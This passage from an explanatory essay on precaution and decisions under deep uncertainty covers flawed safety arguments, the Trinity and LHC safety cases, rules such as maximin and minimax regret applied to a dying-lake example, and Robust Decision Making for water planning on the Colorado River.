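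A medical example shows how a range of probabilities can be enough for a decision. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating him aggressively, without knowing whether he is ill. They score good health without treatment as 1 and untreated illness as 0. Suppose treatment always removes the disease but has side effects, so a treated patient scores 0.9 whether or not he was ill. If the chance of illness is *p*, watching scores 1 − *p* on average, so the doctor should watch if *p* is below 10 per cent and treat if it is above.

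If she can say only that *p* lies between 1 and 5 per cent, she should watch, and if the range is 20 to 40 per cent, she should treat. She doesn't need a more exact figure in either case. If the range is 2 to 30 per cent, watching is better at the low end and treating is better at the high end, so she needs a further rule to choose between them.

Ranges have faults too. Experts can dispute where a range should end as easily as they dispute a single figure. A person who tries to express complete ignorance with a range from 0 to 100 per cent also cannot learn anything. The bottom of that range represents certainty that there is no danger, and no evidence short of the disaster will change that certainty, so the bottom stays at 0.

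A range at least shows disagreement. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, complains that conventional risk assessment reduces many kinds of uncertainty to "single aggregated probabilities". He cites energy, chemicals, genetic modification and industrial regulation as areas where results depend heavily on assumptions, which vary radically between equally authoritative studies. Suppose one team puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 200, which neither team believes. A minister who sees only the average will not know that the teams disagree, and so will not ask why.

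This complaint partly applies to ranges too. If the teams disagree because one counts only deaths and the other also counts the loss of a river, a range of probabilities will hide that. But dropping the numbers does not resolve the disagreement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Probabilities in such cases are often imprecise and contested, and people must derive them from experts' qualitative judgements, but there is nothing else to work with when doing nothing is also a choice. It seems sensible to publish the figures with their spread and the reasons for it.

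### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

A different problem arises when experts agree on a figure and it is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation can give the chance of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is right. To get the chance of disaster itself, we also have to allow for a mistake:

*chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)*

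In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, catastrophe is still unlikely, and we put the chance at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens is then just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

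Nearly all of the total comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's figure had been one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million. Beyond a certain point, a lower figure is no more reassuring unless the calculation behind it is also less likely to be wrong.

The assumed rate of mistakes is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They divide mistakes into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

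Ord and colleagues argue that almost any correction to the report's figure of one in a billion would raise it, because there is hardly any room below it. This is their answer to the objection that a mistake could just as well have made the figure too high. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and we should take the report at face value, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

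The least well-supported number in the sum is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. If we find a mistake in a proof of safety, we are back to the probability we would have given without the proof, which for some fears is close to zero. For example, a mistake in a proof that Sandin's bow tie will not end the world would give us no reason to think the bow tie is dangerous.

Under the formula, a second argument that reaches the same conclusion by an independent route would reduce the part of the total that comes from mistakes. If it too has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both arguments will be flawed in only one case in a million, and that part of the total falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The gain is smaller if both arguments rely on the same theory, because an error in the theory would undermine both.

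### Before the Trinity test

Before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, some scientists on the bomb project considered whether it could ignite the air. Great heat makes light nuclei fuse, which releases more heat. If the nitrogen in the air began to fuse and produced energy faster than the energy escaped, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

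Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the argument against this in August 1946, a year after the test. It is unclear how closely their account follows the wartime reasoning. They compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy hot air loses as radiation. Where they lacked a measurement, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react when they collide, they assumed the most dangerous case. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

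Pessimistic assumptions protect against wrong values for the quantities in a model, but not against something missing from it. The three physicists knew this, and left open a distant possibility that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. They said the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental foundations made further work highly desirable. In October 1945 Teller had told his colleague Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

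The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb were able people who knew that the stakes were high, but they underestimated its yield. They expected 4 to 8 megatons, and the test in March 1954 produced 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the underlying theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

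### Black holes and white dwarfs

Physicists had to make a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built to smash protons together at very high energy. According to some theories with extra dimensions of space, these collisions could create microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking's theory implies that such black holes would evaporate almost at once, but critics asked what would happen if the theory was wrong. A black hole that did not evaporate might settle inside the Earth and consume it.

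Observation provides part of the answer. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth since it formed. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) calculates that more than 3 × 10²² of them had at least the energy of an LHC collision. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about a hundred thousand runs of the collider's whole programme, and the Sun has survived the equivalent of about a billion.

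In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) set out to close a gap in this argument. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates flies on at nearly the speed of light. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. A fast black hole with an electric charge would still slow down in matter and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun is evidence against that danger. But a fast black hole without a charge could pass straight through both.

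Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for denser objects that would have caught such a black hole. Neutron stars are the densest, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that their magnetic fields can slow cosmic rays so much that the collisions are weaker than those in the collider. White dwarfs, the compact remains of stars like the Sun, can have the same problem, but the two physicists found eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field. They then assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. Depending on how gravity behaves at very short distances, either the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun will last, or similar black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see.

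The safety case for the collider is stronger than the one for Trinity. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to calculate what hot nitrogen would do, whereas much of the collider argument rests on what comparable collisions have already done. The cosmic-ray evidence therefore gives some reassurance even about dangers nobody has thought of, as long as the products behave similarly in both settings. Ord and colleagues add that the collider study gives several arguments for safety. Black holes should evaporate, and if they do not, they should keep their charge and stop in ordinary matter. The argument from white dwarfs is needed only if both expectations are wrong.

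Even this kind of evidence can mislead. An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in its safety argument in 2005. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because observers will find their own planet intact whether such disasters are impossible or common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The survival of distant white dwarfs largely avoids the problem, since we would still be here to notice if they had been destroyed.

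Physicists have published no probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference, which is far smaller than the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Ord and colleagues asked what would justify running the machine if the limit were 1,000 deaths on average and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people. Even if the safety argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it too bold to assume so low a chance without further argument. A defender of the collider could fairly argue that the probability is low because a black hole would still have to form, survive, stay in the Earth and grow quickly, but nobody can calculate how low it is.

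### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these methods start with a danger that someone has already identified. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that precaution matters most when one option is well understood and the other depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". Their reasoning, which Dominitz and Manski quote, is that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will underestimate the drawbacks of the less familiar option.

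Dominitz and Manski try to make this exact. They give every state of the world a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary decision theory either includes a state or leaves it out. They also add a residual state for everything nobody has listed. The degrees need not add up to one, so a planner can take one state more seriously without taking another less seriously. Nobody knows how the options would perform in the residual state, but the planner may be able to set limits on how well or badly they could do.

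Suppose a new pesticide scores 10 points higher than the old one across the listed outcomes, after weighting, and the residual state has a membership of 0.1. If the old pesticide would do 20 to 60 points better in the residual state, that advantage is 2 to 6 points after weighting, and the new one is still the better choice. If the old one would do 150 to 300 points better, its weighted advantage is 15 to 30 points, and the comparison favors precaution. If we can only say that the old one would do 20 to 300 points better, its weighted advantage could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points, so the comparison gives no answer.

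The method shows what a defender of precaution has to claim, but it does not supply the numbers. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose a degree for the residual state. Using the method for precaution also requires knowing which option is safe. Manufacturers introduced CFCs as a safe replacement for poisonous or flammable refrigerants, so a cautious buyer in the 1930s might well have chosen them.

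### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If every danger has some probability, however small, a vast enough harm can dominate any decision. A stranger might demand £10 and threaten to use magic to kill 10²⁰ people if we refuse. If we put the chance that he can do it at one in 10¹⁵, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. Preventing that many deaths is worth far more than £10, and if we still refuse, he can threaten to kill even more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. The flawed-argument formula seems to make the problem worse, because it stops us from dismissing a danger completely.

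Ord and colleagues considered a version of this worry, in which their method might forbid someone to drop a pencil. They replied that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two dangers cancel out. The same reply works against the mugger, since we have no more reason to think that refusing will kill people than that paying will. *Big Bang, Low Bar* also recommends looking at who raises the concern. It adds that the objection has little bearing on AI, where the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. Alexander's 33 per cent is an example. A critic can say that such a figure is wrong, but not that the argument relies on multiplying a minute chance by an enormous harm.

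A *de minimis* limit on probability also stops the mugger, but it can fail when many people use it. If the limit is just above one in a million, and laboratories run a million independent experiments, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, every experiment passes, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

The dangers that remain difficult are those with a real mechanism on one side only, as with the collider. If a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of it means 6,500 deaths on average and a one-in-a-billion chance means 6.5, and nobody can measure which figure is closer. Ord and colleagues suggest reducing the chance of a mistake instead. One team would assess the risk while another tried to show that the experiment is dangerous, and the two would then take turns criticising each other's work.

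## Which rule should decide when there are no agreed probabilities?

Two teams may criticise each other's work for years and still disagree about how likely a disaster is. The decision-maker then has to choose without an agreed probability. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, but the rules often give different answers, even about which option is the cautious one.

Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, gives an example in which the rules lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add a large amount of iron acetate to the water or do nothing. According to opinion 1, iron acetate will save the lake, which will otherwise die. According to opinion 2, the lake will recover either way, and according to opinion 3, it will die either way. Everyone agrees that iron acetate will harm land animals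 that drink from the lake, and that this is less bad than losing the lake. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

| | If opinion 1 is right | If opinion 2 is right | If opinion 3 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

### Five rules applied to the lake

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst result of adding iron acetate is a dead lake and sick animals, at −17. The worst result of doing nothing is a dead lake, at −12, so maximin favours doing nothing. The rule needs very little information, because we only have to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

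Minimax regret compares each result with the best one available. If opinion 1 is right, doing nothing scores −12 and adding iron acetate scores −5, so doing nothing has a regret of 7. If opinion 2 or 3 is right, adding iron acetate harms the animals for no benefit, a regret of 5. The largest regret is 5 for adding and 7 for doing nothing, so this rule selects adding. The rule needs more information than maximin, because we have to know how much better one outcome is than another.

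The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of each option's best and worst results, with the weight expressing how pessimistic the decision-maker is. With equal weights, adding scores −11 and doing nothing scores −6. Doing nothing scores higher whatever the weight, because both the best and the worst results of adding are 5 points below those of doing nothing.

Equal weighting treats the three opinions as equally likely and takes the average. Adding averages −9 and doing nothing averages −8, so doing nothing is slightly better under this rule.

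If the authorities did have probabilities, they could compare expected values. Adding iron acetate always subtracts 5 points, and it adds 12 only if opinion 1 is right. It is therefore worth doing if opinion 1 has a probability above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. The probability of opinion 3 does not matter, because if that opinion is right, the lake dies whatever they do.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) is for people who have a set of probabilities, like the ranges that explain most people's choices with Ellsberg's urn. It ranks options by their lowest expected value over the set. Suppose the scientists agree that opinion 3 has a probability of 20 per cent but can only say that opinion 1's is between 30 and 60 per cent. Adding then has an expected value of −7.4 throughout the range, while the expected value of doing nothing falls from −6 when opinion 1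 is at 30 per cent to −9.6 when it is at 60 per cent. Adding has the higher minimum, −7.4 against −9.6, so it is the better option under this rule.

| Rule | Adding iron acetate | Doing nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −17 | −12 | Do nothing |
| Hurwicz, with half the weight on each extreme | −11 | −6 | Do nothing |
| Equal weighting | −9 | −8 | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 5 | 7 | Add |
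| Maxmin expected utility, with the probabilities above | −7.4 | −9.6 | Add |

The advice to be cautious therefore does not settle what the authorities should do. Hansson thinks taking precautions means avoiding bad outcomes, above all the worst ones, so he considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they liked it because it gives some weight to missed benefits. They also showed that, under this rule, a measure that may not work can still be the right choice if the damage without it would be large enough.

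Hansson's choice looks strange to anyone who thinks the point of precaution is to save the lake. Under maximin, only the case in which the lake is already lost affects the decision, and in that case withholding the treatment spares the animals. The authorities therefore withhold a treatment that might save the lake because of opinion 3, on which nothing can save it. If they dismissed opinion 3 as too far-fetched, the worst result of adding the treatment would rise to −5, and adding it would be the maximin choice. Hansson concludes that precaution depends on which scenarios count as possible, and that it is hard to find a principled way to decide which do.

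Maxmin expected utility is also sensitive to this, but less so. If the scientists could agree only that opinion 3 has a probability of at most 50 per cent, adding would score −11 and doing nothing −12, so the rule would favour adding. If they raised the limit to 60 per cent, adding would score −12.2, and the rule would favour doing nothing. Stewart notes that the rule gives the same answers as maximin when the set contains every possible probability, and as expected value when it contains only one.

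### When is it reasonable to look only at the worst case?

Maximin is not a sensible rule in general. Suppose one investment pays 7 in a good year and 6 in a bad one, and another pays 15 in a good year and 5 in a bad one. Maximin picks the first, even if we know that 99 years in 100 are good, so that the first pays 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. That choice makes sense only in special circumstances, for example if the investor will lose her house unless she gets at least 6.

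In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to state those circumstances. He drew on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in an imaginary choice between two kinds of society. The people choosing do not know what position they will have and cannot change their minds later. Rawls thought they should choose the society whose worst position is acceptable over the one whose worst position is intolerable. Gardiner's version has four conditions.

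- The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes. The guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable.
- The outcomes are realistic.

The last condition excludes invented dangers. The philosopher Hopster reports that Henry Shue, a climate ethicist, calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". In Gardiner's everyday example, a family pays a home insurance premium it can afford so that a fire won't ruin the family financially.

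The baby cream from Hansson's later work meets all four conditions. Without data on damaged skin there is no reliable probability, and parents lose very little by buying an ordinary moisturiser. Banning the particles rules out the cancer they might cause in infants, a realistic danger given the tumours in the pigs. An agency that looks only at the worst case will ban them, and it seems to have little to gain from further calculation.

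The dying lake does not meet Gardiner's conditions. The worst that can happen if the authorities do nothing is that the lake dies, which everyone wants to avoid, and the authorities care a great deal about doing better than that. Someone who accepts the conditions can therefore reject maximin for the lake and still accept it for the cream.

Gardiner considers climate change a "paradigmatic application" of his principle. Shue develops the argument by comparing an ambitious policy for cutting emissions with an unambitious one. The ambitious policy can have acceptable consequences for people living now, while the unambitious one might end civilisation, and nobody knows how likely that is. Shue concludes that we must choose the ambitious policy.

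Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) object in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that this describes the ambitious policy too favourably. They think nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like or how to build one in time, and they warn that the measures might bring catastrophic risks of their own. A strict climate policy might also fail because voters could replace the government with one that does nothing about emissions, or because polluting industries could move to countries with weaker rules.

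The possibility of failure is the more damaging point for a maximin argument. If an ambitious policy can fail, its worst case is the climate catastrophe plus the cost of the policy. Climate change then has the same structure as the lake, and under maximin it would be better to save the money. Shue could answer that ambitious cuts make the catastrophe much less likely. That seems a good reason to make them, but it isn't a maximin argument, because maximin ignores likelihoods.

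The conditions fail most clearly when delay also has an unacceptable worst case. Suppose a new vaccine might stop a deadly epidemic but might also have severe side effects. In the worst case, approving it now would kill 900,000 people and waiting for more tests would kill a million. Neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Maximin still favors approving the vaccine, but only because the imagined worst case of approval is slightly less deadly. If someone thought of a side effect that could kill 1.1 million people, maximin would favor waiting, however unlikely that side effect was.

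Governments faced a problem of this kind early in the coronavirus pandemic, when both the disease and the restrictions against it could have been disastrous. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) proposes asking which option would still let people intervene later to prevent the worst outcome. If a government can lift a lockdown before it does lasting damage but cannot recall a virus that has spread, it has a reason to lock down first. This question will not help with every such choice, since some harms of a lockdown, such as a lost year of school, may also be irreparable by the time anyone notices them.

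### What the other rules get wrong

Hurwicz's rule also uses only each option's best and worst results. Suppose the authorities could use a powder that harms the animals as much as iron acetate does and never saves the lake. It scores −17, −5 and −17 under the three opinions. Its best and worst results are the same as those of iron acetate, so Hurwicz's rule rates the two equally, although iron acetate is better under opinion 1 and never worse. Maximin also rates them equally, because it uses only the worst result. The authorities can fix this by first discarding any option that is sometimes worse than another and never better, but they will still ignore differences in the remaining options' intermediate results.

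The result of equal weighting depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose the scientists who hold opinion 1 disagree about why iron acetate works. One group thinks it binds phosphorus, and the other thinks it feeds helpful bacteria. There are now four opinions, two of which imply that iron acetate will save the lake. Adding iron acetate now averages −8 and doing nothing averages −9, so the choice reverses, though nobody has learned anything about whether the treatment works. The same problem undermined counting scenarios as a way to estimate the danger of AI.

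The ranking under minimax regret can reverse when someone adds an option that nobody would choose. Suppose a contractor proposes dredging the lake. Dredging costs 8 points and saves the lake if opinion 3 is right, but kills it if opinion 1 or 2 is right. The regrets are now as follows.

| | If opinion 1 is right | If opinion 2 is right | If opinion 3 is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
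| Add iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Dredge | 15 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Dredging has by far the largest possible regret, so the rule rejects it. But having dredging as an option raises the regret of adding iron acetate from 5 to 9, because under opinion 3 the authorities would have missed a chance to save the lake. The rule now selects doing nothing, though it would select adding iron acetate again if the contractor withdrew his offer.

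This violates a condition called property α, which requires an acceptable option to stay acceptable when other options disappear. Stewart describes it as perhaps the most central property of a consistent choice. The violation makes minimax regret awkward for public decisions, because a lobbyist could change the result by proposing something absurd. A defender of the rule could say that the new option does give people something more to regret, which may be a fair description of regret but doesn't solve this problem.

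Maxmin expected utility has a different problem when information arrives in stages. Suppose researchers rule out opinion 2 and agree that opinions 1 and 3 each have a probability of exactly 50 per cent. Adding has an expected value of −11 and doing nothing −12, so the authorities plan to add. A laboratory then offers them a free test of the sediment, which is equally likely to turn red or blue. The chemists are sure that the colour is related to which opinion is right, but they do not know which colour indicates which opinion. Whether the sediment turns red or blue, the probability of opinion 1 could then be anything from 10 to 90 per cent.

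Before the test, the authorities' best plan is to add iron acetate whatever colour the test shows. Once they see red, however, the lowest expected value of adding it is −15.8, which is worse than the −12 for doing nothing, so they do nothing. They would do the same if they saw blue, for the same reason. They know in advance that they will abandon their plan whatever they learn, so by their original standard they would do better to refuse the test.

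This is a strange result for a rule meant for people who lack information. One remedy is to stick to a plan made in advance, but a later government may see no reason to follow a plan it considers wrong. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein criticised theories of this kind in 2009, and other economists, including Marciano Siniscalchi, have defended them. The problem does not arise for someone with a single precise probability, because any effect of the red result must be balanced by an opposite effect of the blue one.

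### Risks that pass one at a time

All these rules start from scores for the outcomes. A precautionary rule could instead depend on how likely each option makes a catastrophe, as Peterson's condition does. To avoid being absolute, such a rule has to ignore some small risks. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, considered two ways of doing this and found that both conflict with ordinary trade-offs. His example is AI research, which most people support in the hope of benefits such as fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses, even though scholars have warned that AI might cause a catastrophe.

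One way is to overlook small *differences* in risk. Suppose a city is planning a chemical plant, and its rule forbids any plan that is at least five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe than an alternative. The smallest plan carries a 1 per cent risk. Larger ones carry 3, 5 and 7 per cent, and each creates enough extra jobs to make up for the two points of added risk. The city therefore considers each larger plan at least as good as the one before it. But the largest plan is six points riskier than the smallest, so the rule forbids choosing it over the smallest, which makes the city's preferences circular.

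Steel objected to Peterson's version of the argument. He said that people who have only rough categories, such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", cannot say which benefit would exactly make up for a greater risk. Stefánsson replies that his own argument requires only that some benefit at least makes up for some increase in risk, and a person can be sure of that without measuring either.

The other way is to overlook any risk below a fixed limit. This avoids the circle, but risks that each fall below the limit can still add up, as they did for the laboratories with a *de minimis* limit. If the limit is one in a thousand, a regulator would approve each of twenty useful farm chemicals that independently carry a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe. Under the same rule, she should reject the whole set, which carries a risk of about two in a thousand even if the chemicals do not interact.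 Stefánsson says she could avoid this conflict only by considering together every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, which is clearly impossible. Hansson concluded in 1997 that maximin has a similar problem, because caution in each local decision may add up to a lack of caution overall.

Boyer-Kassem (2019), in *Comment*, challenges the scope of Stefánsson's results using the theory of judgment aggregation, which studies how a group should combine its members' opinions on related questions. A committee of three illustrates why that theory might matter here. One member thinks that chemicals A and B are both safe, another thinks that only A is, and the third thinks that only B is. Each member is consistent, but a majority thinks that A is safe, a majority thinks that B is safe, and a majority denies that both are. If public bodies often run into such conflicts anyway, the conflicts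 are not a special defect of precaution. The comparison is limited, because the committee's conflict comes from voting, while Stefánsson's regulator could be a single person.

A more practical reply is to apply the limit to the total risk. The regulator could cap the risk from all farm chemicals together at one in a thousand and approve applications until they reach the cap. She would approve ten and refuse the eleventh, even though it is no more dangerous than the others. That is unfair to the eleventh applicant unless she lets the new chemical compete with those already in use, but governments accept similar unfairness when they issue a fixed number of fishing licences. The cap will not help with dangers whose probabilities nobody can estimate, since she could not tell how much an application would add to the total.

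Stefánsson does not claim to have refuted every form of precaution. His results assume that people can compare at least some likelihoods, so they do not apply to complete ignorance, though he thinks we are almost never in that position. One can also accept the results and keep precaution by giving up one of the conditions it conflicts with, which is how Steel interprets them.

### Using two rules in order

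Of the five rules, maxmin expected utility seems the best general choice for a public body. It uses whatever the experts can agree on, and it becomes more cautious as they agree on less. It can lead the body to abandon plans, but that seems a smaller problem than ignoring everything except the worst case or changing the recommendation when a contractor makes an offer. Maximin is simpler and just as good where Gardiner's conditions hold.

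In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes two grounds for deciding pessimistically. Someone may be pessimistic because the probabilities are imprecise, or because she thinks worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the probabilities are precise. If scientists establish that opinion 1 has a probability of exactly 50 per cent, someone who was pessimistic only because of the imprecision no longer has a reason to be, and will add the iron acetate. Someone who gives worse outcomes extra attention may still refuse, because adding it is the only option that can end at −17.

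Stewart's proposal for combining trade-offs and precaution adds a step to maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. From these, she chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the original lake example, doing nothing is best if opinion 1 has a probability of 30 per cent, and adding is best if it has a probability of 60 per cent. She therefore keeps both options in the first step, and chooses adding in the second.

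The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches reverse the order, so that people avoid catastrophe first and compare expected values afterwards. Suppose the scientists narrow the range for opinion 1 to between 30 and 40 per cent and leave opinion 3 at 20. Doing nothing now has the higher expected value throughout the range, so Stewart's procedure rules out adding iron acetate at the first step. But the lake has only a 20 per cent chance of dying if the authorities add it, and at least a 50 per cent chance if they do nothing. Anyone who regards the lake's death as the catastrophe, and wants above all to make it less likely, will add the iron acetate.

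The two procedures differ here over whether any amount of harm to the animals could justify a greater risk to the lake. Hansson's scores of −5 and −12 imply that it could, because on that scale three harms as bad as the one to the animals outweigh the loss of the lake. People who reject that comparison will reject the scores before applying any of the rules.

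## How do planners build policies that hold up under deep uncertainty?

The rules compared so far apply to a fixed list of options, but planners who work under deep uncertainty spend much of their effort redesigning the options. The authorities at the dying lake could add iron acetate or do nothing, and the harm to land animals made the choice hard. A fence along the shore could keep them away from the treated water. Apart from the cost of the fence, adding iron acetate would then be at least as good as doing nothing whichever opinion was right, so the authorities would hardly need a rule.

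They also start from a different question. A conventional planner asks what will happen, then looks for the plan that does best if the forecast is right. Lempert and colleagues proposed asking which actions today are consistent with our long-term interests. In practice, this means asking when a plan would fail. People who disagree about the forecast can often agree on the answer, because they can work out whether a plan would fail if a river lost a third of its water without agreeing on how likely that loss is.

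### Robust Decision Making, step by step

This work led to a method called Robust Decision Making (RDM). RAND describes it as a cycle in which planners frame the decision, test a plan across many futures, look for its vulnerabilities, compare trade-offs, and then repeat the process with new plans and new futures. The example of an invented town shows how this works.

The town takes its water from a river that can supply 100 units a day, and people use 80. Nobody knows how much drier the river will be by 2050 or how much demand will grow. The planners decide that a plan works if supply at least meets demand in 2050. They start with a conservation programme that repairs pipes and installs efficient appliances, which cuts demand by 20 per cent.

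Next they test the programme. Suppose the river's flow could fall by 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent and demand could grow by any of the same percentages, which makes 25 possible futures. The town has enough water in only 6 of them with the present system, and in 14 with conservation.

The planners then look for what the 11 failures have in common. In nine of them, the river has lost at least 30 per cent of its flow, and the conservation plan works in only one other future that dry. The main threat to the plan is therefore a much drier river. In a real study, with thousands of futures and many more variables, planners use software to search for short descriptions of the conditions in which a plan fails.

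The planners then revise the plan to address this weakness. A plant that removes salt from groundwater would add 20 units a day. The plant works in 15 futures by itself and in 23 when combined with conservation. The combination fails only in the two futures where the river's flow falls by 40 per cent and demand grows by 30 per cent or more. The town could also start with conservation and build the plant only if flow falls by at least 20 per cent. If the plant could be ready at once, this would work in the same 23 futures, and the town would avoid paying for the plant in the ten futures where flow doesn't fall that far.

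| Plan | Futures with enough water (of 25) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Present system | 6 | None |
| Conservation | 14 | £10 million |
| Desalination plant | 15 | £60 million |
| Both at once | 23 | £70 million |
| Conservation now, plant if the flow falls by 20 per cent | 23 | £10 million or £70 million |

The town council still has to choose, but the table narrows the disagreement. Adding the plant to the conservation programme costs £60 million and prevents a shortage in nine futures. If a shortage would cost the town £200 million, the plant is worth building when those nine futures have a combined probability above 30 per cent. A councillor who puts that probability at 40 per cent and one who puts it at 80 can both vote for the plant. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes the computing as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

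### The Colorado River study

The Colorado River supplies seven American states and part of Mexico. In 2012 the states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, completed a study of how to meet demand over the next 50 years. A RAND team joined the study that January and used RDM to find the conditions under which the system would fail to deliver enough water, according to the abstract reprinted in Coyote Gulch's *Rand, Justice, Infrastructure, and Environment* (2013).

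The study combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs, giving 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from modern measurements, some from tree rings and some from climate models. The upstream states mostly failed to send enough water downstream in futures where the long-run average flow was low and a severe drought lasted several years.

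The team then tested packages of measures across the futures. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, report that urban and farm conservation and groundwater desalination helped consistently. Seawater desalination and underground water storage were among the options that had harder trade-offs and might suit futures in which people invest more. The states could therefore start on conservation without first agreeing about the future climate.

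The study did not commit anyone to saving water or building anything. Its clearest effect was on how Reclamation plans. DMDU Society's *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) dates the agency's interest in these techniques to the 2012 study, and Reclamation used them again when it prepared new operating rules for the river after 2026. This is good evidence that planners can use RDM on a large and bitterly contested problem, but much weaker evidence that RDM leads to better results than a conventional study, because nobody has managed the same river using each method and compared the results.

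### Who chooses the futures?

In the invented town, succeeding in 14 of the 25 futures would mean a 56 per cent chance of success only if all 25 were equally likely, which nobody has claimed.

The range of futures planners choose can also change which option does better. The desalination plant alone beats conservation alone by 15 futures to 14. If the planners had left out flow losses of 30 and 40 per cent as too extreme, 15 futures would remain, and conservation would do better by 13 to 12. Leaving out the driest futures has the same effect on the count as giving them a probability of zero, but nobody has to defend that probability in public.

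*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* studies the Colorado basin, where hundreds of water rights holders compete for a limited supply. It compares four sets of futures: one close to recent conditions, one based on climate projections, one based on reconstructions of the distant past, and one spanning the range of the other three. Planners who sample futures often treat every value as equally likely and every factor as independent of the others. According to the paper, these assumptions can affect which factors seem most important and which policies seem most robust.

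A defender of RDM can reply that the futures are meant to expose failures, not to be counted. Conservation usually fails once the river has lost 30 per cent of its flow, however many dry futures the planners include. This is a good defence of searching for vulnerabilities, as long as the sample includes some dry futures, but not of ranking plans by the number of futures in which they work.

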